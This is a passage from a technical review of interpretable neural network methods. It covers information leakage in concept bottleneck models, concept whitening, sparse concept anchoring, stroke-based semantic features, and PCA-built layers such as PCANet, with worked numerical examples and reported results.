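The surplus can also concern another concept. Suppose four kinds of bird are equally common: with or without black wings, and with a hooked or a straight beak. The labels for wing and beak are then independent. Let the wing unit output 0.71 for a black wing with a hooked beak and 0.62 for a black wing with a straight one, and 0.29 and 0.21 for the same beaks without a black wing. Its activation is always on the correct side of 0.5, but it also identifies the beak. The score for leakage between concepts i and j is

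ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ))).

If the beak unit is accurate and takes two values, the wing and beak activations share 1 bit. Their entropies are 2 bits and 1 bit, so the score is 1/√2, or about 0.7. Correcting the wing activation to 0 or 1 would also erase the beak information in it. The formula subtracts I(cᵢ; cⱼ) because real concepts often occur together, and accurate units should reflect that.

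A score of zero does not prove that a unit carries only what its name says. A label might carry half a bit of information about the species, and the unit could lose that half bit but gain another half bit about the species from the background. The difference would then be zero, although the unit no longer matches its name. Two units can also identify the species together even if neither is informative alone, which a score for single concepts would miss.

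Debole and colleagues measure leakage across sets of concepts. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, then add them one at a time, weakest first. At each step they compare how well the learned and the true values predict the answer. The score averages the learned values' advantage over the steps where they do better. Because the first concepts added should barely help predict the answer, a leak in them shows up early.

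### Which pixels a concept unit responds to

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) examined which parts of an image influenced each concept's activation. Their main method, integrated gradients, gradually changes a baseline image, here random noise, into the photograph and adds up each pixel's effect on the activation. This produces a saliency map, which highlights the most influential pixels. For "wing pattern", the map covered the whole bird, whether the network's two parts were trained jointly or independently. For "leg colour", none of the three methods they tried highlighted the leg. The networks had predicted the concepts correctly in these photographs.

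They caution that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. But the patch experiment by Saralajew and colleagues, which did not use saliency maps, also found that networks predicted wing and body attributes from the head.

A unit can respond to the wrong part of an image without leaking extra information. For example, a unit named "black wing" could base its output on the bird's head, but if it outputs exactly 1 each time the wing is black, its value carries no more than the label. A unit that responds only to wing pixels could still leak by encoding the shape of the feathers as well as their colour. Saliency maps can therefore cast doubt on a unit's name, but measuring leakage requires a comparison with the true concept values.

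Margeloiu and colleagues also made this comparison on the knee x-rays, testing networks with a single concept in the bottleneck against a predictor given that concept's true value. The predictor's error in estimating the severity of arthritis was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained networks had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. The single unit must therefore have carried information about severity beyond the concept it was named after.

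Networks trained in separate stages came much closer to the true-value predictor. The sequential version, whose second part learns from predicted concepts, still had a slightly lower error on nine of the ten concepts. A small leak through graded values could explain this.

### Shuffled labels and true concepts

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) describes a way to test whether a bottleneck network's answers depend on the meaning of its concepts. Each training image keeps its correct answer but gets the full list of concept labels from another image chosen at random. Each concept remains as common as before, and concepts that went together still do, but the labels contain no information about the image or its class. The experimenter shuffles the validation data in the same way, retrains the network with the same settings, and measures its accuracy on the test images. If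 its answers depend on what the concepts mean, the network should do no better than chance.

Park applied the test to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 892 concepts that CLIP had labelled. A bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts scored 1.0%, which is chance. A stochastic bottleneck, which models how the concepts vary together, scored 5.0%, a slight leak. A label-free bottleneck, whose units approximate CLIP's graded scores, reached 65.3%, about as high as with the correct labels, so its accuracy evidently doesn't depend on which concept belongs to which image. Because the test involves retraining, it shows what leakage a design permits but can't measure how much a particular trained network leaks.

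To test the finished network, a researcher can first record its accuracy with its own concept predictions, then replace all of them with the true values and run only the final classifier. If the classifier uses what the concepts mean, the true values should make it more accurate. The replacement values should stay within the range the classifier was trained on. For label-free networks, Park sets each activation to its average over the training images with the same label.

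Skirzyński and colleagues ran this test on 25 of the bird species, using attributes that people had labelled for each photograph. With the true values, accuracy rose from 39.6% to 70.6% for a bottleneck trained on the human labels and fell from 84.8% to 44.5% for a label-free one. Both results come from a single training run. On photographs of skin lesions, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 83.8% for a bottleneck with labels from clinicians. The label-free version's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after up to two corrections but recovered to 68.8% after all of them, so partial corrections are worth testing too.

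Accuracy could also fall because CLIP's scores for a phrase track something different from what the human annotators meant by it. Rounding the network's own predictions to yes or no separates the two explanations, since it changes no concept from present to absent. If rounding lowers accuracy as much as using the true values does, as it did in the robot experiments, the likely cause is leakage. A rise in accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, because a classifier can use the concepts properly and also use additional information.

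### Measured leakage

Activations vary continuously, so researchers can only estimate their mutual information with the answer. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of these estimates depends on the classifier used. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. They tested their measure almost entirely on synthetic data, where the experimenter controls the amount of surplus information. The task leakage score is nevertheless becoming standard, and Alshami and colleagues adopted it for their 2026 benchmark, averaging it over all concepts.

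Skirzyński and colleagues measured leakage on their computer-drawn robots, in one training run per design. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, a concept embedding model 0.098, and a probabilistic version with random vectors 0.108. One would expect this order because a vector has more room for surplus information than a single number, but one run per design is too few to establish the exact sizes.

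A low leakage score means little unless the model uses its concepts to compute the answer. An energy-based bottleneck scored only 0.002, but until someone corrects a concept, it predicts the answer from an encoding of the image and bypasses its concept predictions, so those predictions did not need to carry extra information. With the right list of concepts, its accuracy was 87.3% before any correction and 85.0% after up to one correction, which switched it to predicting from the concepts. Before that switch, the concepts fail the condition of nativeness.

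Concept embeddings can also contain an unlisted concept in a form that some classifiers cannot reliably read. When the robots' concept list omitted general foot shape, a probe could still predict the shape of unlisted kinds of feet from the embeddings with 99% accuracy, but probes trained only on the listed kinds were 30% to 90% accurate on the unlisted ones.

### Why ordinary training creates no bottleneck

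*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective. The concept loss makes each activation zⱼ predict its concept cⱼ, which increases I(zⱼ; cⱼ), but it does not limit I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ), the information about the image x that the activation carries beyond the concept. In principle, one activation could encode the whole image. For example, the concept loss would hardly distinguish 0.7012 from 0.7143, so the 0.7 could stand for "black wing" and the later digits for the species number, 12 or 143.

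Researchers have tested whether a unit carries only what its name says by leaving some known attributes off the concept list. They trained one classifier to predict an omitted attribute from the true concepts, and another to predict it from both those concepts and the network's activations. The second classifier's improvement over the first, as a share of the attribute's entropy, measures how much extra information the activations hold.

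One of their tasks was to identify an object's shape in computer-drawn scenes from Shapes3D. The scene's orientation didn't help with this task, yet a concept bottleneck's activations still removed 21% of the uncertainty about it, compared with 43% for an ordinary network. The figure was 46% for the energy-based design, which had the lowest score on the robots. Whether that design appears to leak seems to depend on which of its activations one measures.

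### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before the final classifier receives it, so that 0.62 and 0.71 both become yes. A rounded unit that always agrees with its label carries exactly the information in the label. It can carry extra information only through wrong predictions, which are included in the measurement of concept accuracy.

Rounding lowers accuracy only slightly when the concept list is long. Park found that accuracy fell from 67.5% to 67.3% on the bird dataset, with 112 concepts, and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100. With a short list, accuracy can fall severely, as it did on PartImageNet.

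Rounding also discards the network's uncertainty, which could help it to revise related concepts after a correction. Park's design restores this by learning a set of typical concept profiles, such as "black wings and a black body", and giving each image a probability for every profile. Suppose two profiles are equally likely. The first makes a black wing 90% likely and a hooked beak 80% likely, and the second makes them 10% and 20% likely. Confirming the black wing raises the probability of the first profile from 0.5 to

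(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The probability of a hooked beak then rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The final classifier still receives only yes-or-no values, and the design scored 1.0% in the shuffled-label test. On the birds, five corrections brought it to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for a plain yes-or-no bottleneck. The bird labels probably help because they are the same for every photograph of a species, so a few attributes can almost determine the rest. Labels that vary between photographs of one species would be a harder test.

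Almudévar and colleagues instead add the missing restriction to the loss. Their penalty measures how far an activation is from a value that depends only on the concept: 3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent. With f for the activation before noise, the penalty for a concept that is present reduces to

½(f − 3)².

Both crows and blackbirds have black wings, so the penalty pulls their activations towards the same number. The network also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which obscures small gaps. The probabilities 0.62 and 0.71 are 0.49 and 0.90 before the sigmoid function converts them. With this noise, even the best classifier could tell the two apart only 58% of the time.

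The table gives their results on the birds and on MPI3D, a set of pictures of an object on a robot arm. The task on MPI3D is to identify the object's shape. "Surplus" is how much of the uncertainty about omitted, task-related attributes the activations remove. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Surplus, MPI3D | Accuracy, MPI3D | Surplus, birds | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.0 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 77.4 |
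| Concept bottleneck | 28.1 | 99.9 | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Concept embeddings | 43.2 | 100.0 | 3.9 | 77.5 |
| Weak penalty | 10.7 | 92.7 | 3.4 | 78.3 |
| Medium penalty | 6.7 | 46.0 | 2.8 | 77.4 |
| Strong penalty | 0.0 | 24.9 | 2.4 | 73.5 |

On MPI3D, the strong penalty removed all the measured surplus, but accuracy fell by three quarters. Two designs that pass on only yes-or-no concepts scored 24.2%, so a network using only the listed concepts could probably answer correctly no more than about a quarter of the time. Almudévar and colleagues think accuracy fell because the network stopped relying on unnamed information, since it still predicted the concepts perfectly. The evidence from the birds is weaker, because the drop in surplus from 3.8% to 2.4% is not much larger than the variation between runs.

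The builder also has to choose how strong to make the penalty without knowing which attributes are missing from the list. Almudévar and colleagues suggest using measures of how closely the activations match the concept labels. These measures tracked the surplus well in their experiments.

Another remedy is to add an unlabeled channel. Almudévar and colleagues propose this as future work, and the language model Steerling-8B already has one. Each named unit can then carry only what its name says. But as with any unnamed input, the final classifier may rely on the channel so heavily that correcting a concept has little effect.

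### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake when the concept list is incomplete, because a leak-free network would then lose more accuracy than most people would accept. A list is complete if I(y; x | c) is close to zero, meaning that the image adds almost nothing about the answer once the concepts are known.

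The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The surplus must supply the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and it must be separate from the part of the activation that changes when someone corrects a concept. To encourage this, training adds a second loss on the answer, computed with every concept set to its true value. If corrections leave the surplus r intact, the lowest value this loss can reach is

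H(y | c, r) = H(y | c) − I(y; r | c).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network, so training can reduce the loss only by making r more informative about what the concepts leave out. No term directly enforces the separation between r and the concepts. The paper conjectures that it arises because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reusing a concept that is already encoded is simpler than encoding it again.

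The main experiment kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts and added 500 unnamed activations. With the extra loss, this network identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without the unnamed activations. It predicted the concepts about as well as the bottleneck did, and its bird identification improved more when those predictions were corrected by hand. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species were the same in the two final classifiers, nearly as many as between two training runs of the ordinary bottleneck. Without the extra loss, only 2.0 were the same.

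These results refute the claim that leakage always makes a network impossible to correct. They are less convincing as evidence that a leaky network's explanations can be trusted. Even if the five largest weights all belong to named concepts, 500 small contributions can together decide the answer, and the gap of 26 percentage points suggests that the unnamed activations matter a great deal. The paper argues in response that even a leak-free network cannot fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. But if such a network uses only yes-or-no concepts, their values fully determine its prediction, even when the prediction is wrong.

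Under the five conditions on a name, moving the surplus into a separate channel makes the names of the units more accurate but reduces coverage. This can suit someone who mainly wants to correct the network. It is less suitable for someone checking that the answer doesn't depend on, say, a patient's sex, because the unnamed channel could carry that information. The paper acknowledges that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but describes them as a problem of neural networks in general.

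The same loss can give meaning to units that never had concept labels as targets. Another experiment in the paper used 22 neurons in an otherwise ordinary network. Training repeatedly set them to the true concept values and penalised errors on the answer. The network's answers could then be corrected through those neurons, and the neurons' own activations came to predict the concepts. The matching neuron was more active for a photograph with a concept than for one without it about 81% of the time, compared with 94% for the units of a bottleneck trained on the labels.

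## Fixing the axes of a convolutional layer

A concept bottleneck needs training images labelled for every concept, and it computes its answer only from those concepts. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) proposed a less demanding method, which assigns a few chosen concepts to chosen channels of a convolutional network and leaves the other channels unassigned. Each concept needs only a set of example pictures, which can come from a different dataset than the one the network is learning to classify.

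Concept whitening replaces a batch normalisation layer, a standard part of image networks that subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Batch normalisation can leave the channels correlated. Concept whitening also removes these correlations, then rotates the axes towards the concepts.

### Why whitening leaves the axes free

Let the columns of Z be the activation vectors of n samples, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Whitening computes

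ψ(Z) = W(Z − μ1ᵀ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.

After whitening, every dimension has a variance of 1 and no two dimensions are correlated. But many matrices W meet this condition. If W meets it, so does QᵀW for any orthogonal matrix Q, because (QᵀW)ᵀ(QᵀW) = WᵀQQᵀW = WᵀW.

Take the covariance matrix [[2, 1], [1, 2]] from the wing-and-beak example, whose eigenvalues are 3 and 1. One way to whiten is to find a photograph's coordinates along the two eigenvectors and divide each by the square root of its eigenvalue. A photograph that differs from the average by (3, 1) becomes (1.6, 1.4). Another way, called ZCA whitening, then turns the result back towards the original axes. With the eigenvectors in D and the eigenvalues in Λ, its matrix is

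W = D Λ^(−1/2) Dᵀ ≈ [[0.79, −0.21], [−0.21, 0.79]],

and the same photograph becomes (2.2, 0.2). Both results are correctly whitened, and so is any rotation of them. The whitened photographs vary equally in every direction, so their variance gives no reason to prefer one pair of axes.

Example pictures give a reason to choose one set of axes over another. Suppose that, after whitening, photographs of black wings average (1, 1) and photographs of hooked beaks average (−1, 1). The second coordinate averages 1 for both groups, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Turning the axes by 45 degrees moves the wing average to (1.41, 0) and the beak average to (0, 1.41), so the first axis now corresponds to black wings and the second to hooked beaks.

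### Learning the rotation

Let q₁, q₂ and so on be the columns of Q, each of which is one axis. For k concepts, with nⱼ example pictures of concept j, the rotation should

maximise Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ qⱼᵀψ(zᵢ) subject to QᵀQ = I,

where the inner sum runs over the examples of concept j. In the two-dimensional case, the 45-degree turn raises this total from 2 to 2.83. Without the constraint, one could raise it without limit by lengthening the axes, or give two similar concepts the same axis.

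Training alternates between two tasks. The network learns to classify its main images while Q stays fixed. After every 20 batches, the network's weights stay fixed instead, the example pictures pass through it, and Q takes one step towards a better alignment. An ordinary gradient step would leave Q no longer orthogonal, so Chen and colleagues use the Cayley transform,

Q ← (I + (η/2)A)⁻¹(I − (η/2)A)Q, where A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ.

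Here G is the gradient of the alignment loss and η is the step size. The factor in front of Q is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, where A has a and −a off the diagonal, it rotates the axes by 2 arctan(ηa/2). Finding the best rotation is intractable in general, so the procedure finds a good one instead.

Because each convolutional channel is a map, Chen and colleagues treat every position in every image as a separate sample when whitening, and they apply the same rotation to the channels at every position. To score an image on a concept, they take the largest value in each small region of the channel's map and average those values. A builder can start from a trained network, replace one normalisation layer, and train for one more pass through the data.

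### Accuracy and purity on scene photographs

The main experiments used Places365, a collection of photographs of places in 365 categories. The concepts came from MS COCO, whose images have boxes around 80 kinds of object. Chen and colleagues cropped each box to make an example picture. They chose three concepts at random for each run. The table gives the percentage of photographs classified correctly, averaged over five runs and over the layers where they placed the module.

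| Base network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

The module therefore barely reduces accuracy. Going from three concepts to nine in ResNet18 lowered accuracy by less than half a point. However, the module constrains the network less than a bottleneck does, because the classifier can still use all the unnamed channels.

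Chen and colleagues measured what they call the purity of an axis by computing how often a picture of its concept activates it more strongly than a picture of another object does. This measure, the AUC, is 0.5 for an axis unrelated to the concept. In the 16th layer of ResNet18 it was 0.99 for "airplane", 0.97 for "person" and 0.91 for "bed". In the second layer it was 0.82, 0.76 and 0.69. Across 14 concepts, the axes were generally purer than the best single channel of an ordinary network and the directions that a linear classifier found in such a network.

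The pictures that activated each axis most strongly show why the early layers scored lower. In the 16th layer, they contained the objects the axes were named after. In the second layer, the "airplane" axis responded to white or grey objects on a blue background, the "bed" axis to warm colours, and the "person" axis to dark scenes with vertical streaks of light. Two layers of filters cannot recognise an airplane, so training aligned the axis with the closest feature they can compute. Chen and colleagues reasonably present these results as discoveries about how the network builds up a concept, but the results also mean that "airplane" is the wrong name for that axis. A replacement name would be uncertain too, because the second-layer "bed" axis seemed to respond to boundaries between colours when they scored each map by its single largest value.

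They also moved the module from layer to layer and tracked how single photographs ranked. A blue bed ranked high on "airplane" in the early layers and high on "bed" in the later ones. A sunset ranked low on "airplane" in the early layers because of its warm colours, but rose in the deeper layers, perhaps because the network uses sky to detect airplanes. When a concept was missing from the main photographs, some late axes responded to substitutes, such as tents on the "umbrella" axis and wooden slats on the "bench" axis.

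Chen and colleagues tested whether the classifier uses a named axis by shuffling the axis's values among the test images and dividing the new loss by the old one. A ratio near 1 means the classifier hardly uses the axis. Shuffling the "airplane" axis clearly raised the loss for "airfield" but barely changed it for "bedroom", so axes in late layers do help compute related answers.

High purity in this sense doesn't rule out leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, trained classifiers to predict each concept j from the network's representation of each concept i, and arranged their AUCs in a matrix P̂. They built a second matrix P in the same way from the true labels. With k concepts, their impurity score is

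2‖P̂ − P‖ / k,

where the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. When they tried it on artificial activations, it gave 0.05 if each unit held only its own concept and 0.23 if each unit secretly held all five.

On small synthetic tasks, such as recognising computer-drawn shapes, concept bottlenecks were the least impure of the methods compared. Concept whitening was about as impure as methods that received no concept labels, or more so. The impurity score also rises when a unit predicts its own concept badly, so some of whitening's impurity may not be leakage. But whitening does little to prevent leakage, because it removes only linear correlation. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, then x and x² are uncorrelated, even though x determines x².

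### Unassigned axes and correlated concepts

With seven concepts, 505 of the 512 channels in the 16th layer of ResNet18 have no name. They are uncorrelated with the named axes and with one another, but rotating them among themselves does not change the alignment objective, so the method gives them no meaning.

The unnamed axes can matter more than the named ones. Chen and colleagues trained ResNet18 to detect malignant skin lesions in 9,058 images, with the concepts "age under 20" and "size at least 10 mm". Balanced accuracy, which counts malignant and benign lesions equally, was 72.3% with the module and 71.7% without it. Shuffling the age axis made almost no difference, while the size axis mattered more than about three quarters of the axes. The most important axis, number 76, had no assigned concept. In the images that activated it most, the decisive regions tended to lie along the lesion's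 border, and doctors regard an irregular border as a warning sign of melanoma. The images had no border labels, so Chen and colleagues could not test whether the axis detects irregular borders.

Correlated concepts cause another problem, because whitening forces their axes to be uncorrelated. Airplanes and sky, for example, often appear together. If the two concepts have a correlation of ρ and one axis is perfectly correlated with "airplane", the other axis can have a correlation of at most √(1 − ρ²) with "sky". For ρ = 0.6, the limit is 0.8. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict, and suggest giving each general topic a group of axes that can be correlated with one another.

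Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, found the problem in a set of 9,173 pictures of crops and weeds. When they plotted pictures on the axes for two varieties of apple, Melrose and Fuji, ordinary concept whitening put nearly all of them in the corner meant for Melrose. Their version adds a term to the rotation objective that also aligns pictures of a general class with the axes of its subclasses. Another loss keeps sibling classes apart, but closer to each other than to more distantly related classes. These changes separated the two varieties better in the plots. Accuracy with ResNet50 was 69.5%, against 69.3% for the ordinary method, but it varied by more than three points between runs. Ordinary concept whitening doesn't always fail on similar concepts, since Chen and colleagues found that their axes separated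 buses from cars.

*Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability* (Barton, Le and colleagues, 2026), a successor from Rudin's group, follows the suggestion about topics. It divides the layer into subspaces for high-level concepts, so that "blue wing" and "blue tail" no longer compete in one rotation of the whole layer. Other papers apply the method beyond photographs. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) uses it to classify crystals, and *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content* (2025) applies whitening and concept alignment to a language model's activations to make its answers safer.

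Axes are sometimes interpretable even when no concepts were assigned to them. *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026) reports that whitened axes of CLIP, obtained without retraining, correspond to groups such as animals, vehicles, plants and food. The axes stay partly mixed where neighbouring values in the model's spectrum are close together, much as PCA does not determine unique axes when directions have equal variance.

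### Anchoring one concept with a few labels

A builder who cares about only one or two concepts can leave the layer unwhitened and simply pull those concepts towards fixed directions. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested this on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The inputs were colours, each given as amounts of red, green and blue. The network encoded a colour as a vector ẑ of length one with four dimensions, and training added the penalty

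1 − ẑ·v, where v = (1, 0, 0, 0),

for samples with the label "red". A labelled colour at 60 degrees from v incurs a penalty of 0.5, and one lying exactly on v incurs none. Another term, which needs no labels, pushes different colours apart.

On average, only 83 of the 96,064 training samples had the label, and the labels were deliberately noisy. The forum post *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* describes an earlier version of the experiment, in which even pure red was labeled only about half the time. Red still ended up in the intended place in all 60 training runs.

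Knowing the direction in advance makes it easy to remove the concept. Fraser and Wielopolski subtracted the red component, replacing ẑ with ẑ − (ẑ·v)v, so that (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0.6, 0, 0). The mean squared error in reconstructing pure red rose from 0 to 0.28, about the same as if the network had returned a middle grey. Lime, cyan and purple were unaffected.

Permanently deleting the dimension by setting its weights to zero also ruined cyan. Cyan is the opposite of red, and the network had apparently stored it on the negative half of the same axis, so "red" was an incomplete name for the coordinate, although every label had been about red. To reserve the axis for red, Fraser and Wielopolski added a fifth dimension and penalties that pushed all samples away from the red axis, while the anchor pulled labelled reds back. Deletion then raised the error to 0.34 for red and left cyan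 intact. These figures come from networks they selected for precise removal, and with the reserved axis the precision of deletion varied considerably between runs.

Colours are an unusually easy case. They have three degrees of freedom, as does the surface of a sphere in four dimensions, so the network never had to fit many features into too little space. Similarity between colours is also easy to calculate, unlike similarity between two cases of deception. The experiment cannot show how many concepts one can anchor before they interfere with one another or with the main task. It also did not test a transformer, where the concept might bypass an anchored layer through the residual stream.

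### Layers made of recognisable shapes

Satkiewicz (2024), in *Towards White Box Deep Learning*, uses no concept labels and instead restricts what a unit can compute. A "semantic feature" has three parts: a base pattern f, a set P of permitted adjustments, and a function L that applies an adjustment p to the pattern. For an input d, the unit outputs the best match over all the adjusted patterns,

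max over p in P of match(d, L(p)(f)).

For a pen stroke, the adjustments might be slight shifts, rotations and stretches. The unit's output measures how well the image matches the stroke under the best-fitting adjustment, and anyone can display the stroke as a picture. The designer fixes what kind of thing a unit can represent, and training determines the particular stroke.

Satkiewicz built a network of about 5,000 parameters to tell handwritten 3s from 5s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. One layer sorts pixels into off, undecided and on, and another checks whether each pixel lies on a bright line. The next has eight stroke features with 32 adjustments each, four intended for each digit. The final layer adds 1.07 times the strongest match among the strokes for 3 and subtracts each match among the strokes for 5, with weights between 0.71 and 0.81. If the first four outputs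 are 5, 1, 0 and 2 and the other four are 1, 0, 2 and 0, the score for 3 is

1.07 × 5 − 0.78 × 1 − 0.80 × 2 = 2.97.

The corresponding score for 5 is −4.31. Every contribution to the answer passes through one of eight strokes that a person can look at, whereas a whitened layer with seven named channels out of 512 leaves most of its channels unnamed.

The network classified 99.5% of the test images correctly. It also got about 92% right under an adversarial attack, which alters pixels deliberately to cause mistakes, without having trained on such attacks. The stroke layer was just as readable when applied directly to the image, but it was easy to fool, so the network's robustness is not evidence that the strokes are meaningful. Adding the pixel-sorting layer raised accuracy under attack from 0% to about 86%, probably because of its thresholds. The attack could change a pixel's brightness by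 at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a black pixel stayed below 0.365, where "off" ends, and a white one stayed above 0.556, where "on" begins. Photographs lack this margin because they contain many intermediate shades.

The evidence that people can understand the strokes is Satkiewicz's own inspection of eight pictures; Satkiewicz did not test whether other people would describe them the same way. A preliminary version for all ten digits used 50 stroke features and about 20,000 parameters, and reached about 98% accuracy, or 80% under attack. Digits are centred, nearly black and white, and made of lines, so a designer can specify which changes preserve a stroke's meaning. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Satkiewicz reports promising early results but says choosing the permitted adjustments needs careful engineering.

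## Building layers from principal components

To build a layer out of strokes, Satkiewicz had to decide in advance how a stroke could shift, turn or stretch. Principal component analysis leaves fewer choices to the designer, who can use the leading components of a set of images as a layer's weights without further training. It is then clear where every weight came from, though the resulting dimensions may not have a clear meaning.

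### Scoring digits by their components

In *Bucketed PCA Neural Networks with Neurons Mirroring Signals*, Shen (2021) builds a two-layer network of this kind for the MNIST digits. Each 28-by-28-pixel image is a vector x of 784 numbers. Shen divides each vector by its length, so that a faint 8 and a brighter copy of it become identical, and then runs PCA separately on the roughly 6,000 training images of each digit. Shen skips the usual first step of subtracting the average image, so the first component for a digit is close to the digit's average shape.

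The network keeps a digit's leading components until those left over account for at most 20% of the images' total squared length. That takes about 13 components per digit, or about 130 in all. Each component v is the weight vector of one unit in the first layer. For component k of digit α, the unit's response is

zₖ(α) = x · vₖ(α).

The second layer squares the responses and adds them up for each digit:

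u(α) = Σₖ zₖ(α)².

The network's answer is the digit with the largest score. Suppose there were only three components per digit, and an image gave responses of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.2 to the components for 8 and 0.7, −0.4 and 0.1 to those for 3. The scores would be

u(8) = 0.64 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.77

u(3) = 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.66,

and the network would answer 8. Because the image has length one and a digit's components are at right angles, the score is the share of the image's squared length that those components can reconstruct. The network therefore picks the digit whose components reconstruct the image best. Setting the third response for 8 to zero lowers the score for 8 by exactly 0.04, so each unit takes part in the computation and has an effect that one can state in advance.

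Shen displayed the first four components for 8 as pictures and read the first as the average 8. The second seemed to capture differences in slant, the third horizontal displacement or thickening, and the fourth vertical displacement or variation. These are one person's readings of four pictures, and Shen gave two different features for the third component. The "8" in each name is better supported, because labels determined which images the component came from.

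The network's accuracy is no evidence for the finer names, such as the claim that slant has its own axis. The scores use squared responses, which have no sign, so leaning left and leaning right add the same amount. The scores also don't depend on the choice of axes within a digit's set of components. If we turn the first two axes for 8 by 45 degrees, the responses 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.35 and 0.78, and their squares still add up to 0.73. Any rotation of the 13 components among themselves would leave every prediction unchanged.

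This version classified 93.49% of the test images correctly, almost exactly its accuracy on the training images. Shen then added copies of each component rotated 12 degrees in either direction and gave each digit the best of its three scores, which raised test accuracy to 94.09%. Rotating a component has the same effect on the response as rotating the image the other way, so there is no need to rotate the image.

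Shen also used the network's mistakes to extend it. It had misread many 7s as 4s, including 7s with a hooked top and a bar through the stem, as many people in continental Europe write them. Shen ran a separate PCA on each group of at least 20 training images with the same true digit and the same wrong answer, and on the correctly classified images of each digit. Each digit's score came from its best-scoring group. These groups alone gave 94.93% accuracy, and together with the rotations they gave 96.12%. An ordinary network with layers of 400 and 10 units reached 98.15%, so the PCA network made about twice as many errors.

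"Seven with a bar" is a good name for one of these groups, but the method doesn't require groups to have names. Shen assumes that a large group of identical mistakes has some systematic cause.

Shen concludes that about 96 of the 98 percentage points of accuracy an ordinary network achieves on MNIST are interpretable. The experiment shows that a method with a simple derivation can get 96% of the digits right, but not that the ordinary network reaches its answers in a similar way. Shen observes that the ordinary network's first-layer weights look almost random.

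### Stacking components in PCANet

Components of whole images work for MNIST because the digits are centred and similar in size. Objects in photographs vary more in position and scale, so builders usually apply PCA to small patches and stack several stages. *PCANet* (Chan, Jia and colleagues, 2014) describes an early example.

For MNIST, PCANet takes the 7 by 7 patch around every pixel, subtracts the patch's average, and runs PCA on the patches from all the training images. The eight leading components become filters, which turn an image into eight maps. PCANet then collects patches from these maps, runs PCA again, and applies eight new filters to each map.

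The output stage replaces each of the 64 resulting values at a position with 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It then combines the eight bits from each first-stage map into a binary number between 0 and 255. For example, if only the first, third and fourth second-stage filters give positive values, the number is 1 + 4 + 8 = 13. The network counts how often each number occurs in each block of the image and passes the counts to a linear classifier, the only part that needs labels.

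Every step before the values are converted to bits is linear, so away from the image's edges, two successive 7-by-7 filters are equivalent to a single 13-by-13 filter, which can be displayed as a picture. This gives even second-stage values an exact visual description. The counts can also be described exactly, for example as "the number of positions in this block with code 13", but each code stands for a combination of eight signs, in which few people would recognise a feature.

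PCANet misclassified 0.66% of the MNIST test images. Chan and colleagues also tried random filters in the same design and got an error of 0.63%, a difference too small to matter. Random filters come from a known procedure, just as principal components do, but they don't represent anything in particular. High accuracy on MNIST is therefore weak evidence that the filters are meaningful.

PCA helped on harder tasks. With random noise behind the digits, the error was 6.2% with PCA filters and 13.5% with random ones. On photographs of faces that differed in lighting, expression and pose, the network with PCA filters recognised 66% and the one with random filters 42%. On CIFAR-10, PCANet classified 77.1% of images correctly, or 78.7% with filters of two sizes. The best network listed for comparison reached 89.6%.

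PCANet's designers expected it to struggle with large photograph collections whose objects vary widely in scale and pose. Adding stages was also difficult because the number of output features grows exponentially with depth. A later paper with the same main title, *PCANet* (2016), still treated it as an open question why such simple units work so well, even though the source of every filter was known.

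### A convolutional network without backpropagation

PCANet replaces the usual final layers with counts and a separate classifier. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks via Feedforward Design* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) keeps the structure of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from 1998, and changes only how its weights are set. Designers normally train such a network by backpropagation, which repeatedly works backwards from the error in the answer to find how each weight should change. The feedforward design instead computes each layer's weights from the output of the layer before it, in a single pass from input to answer.

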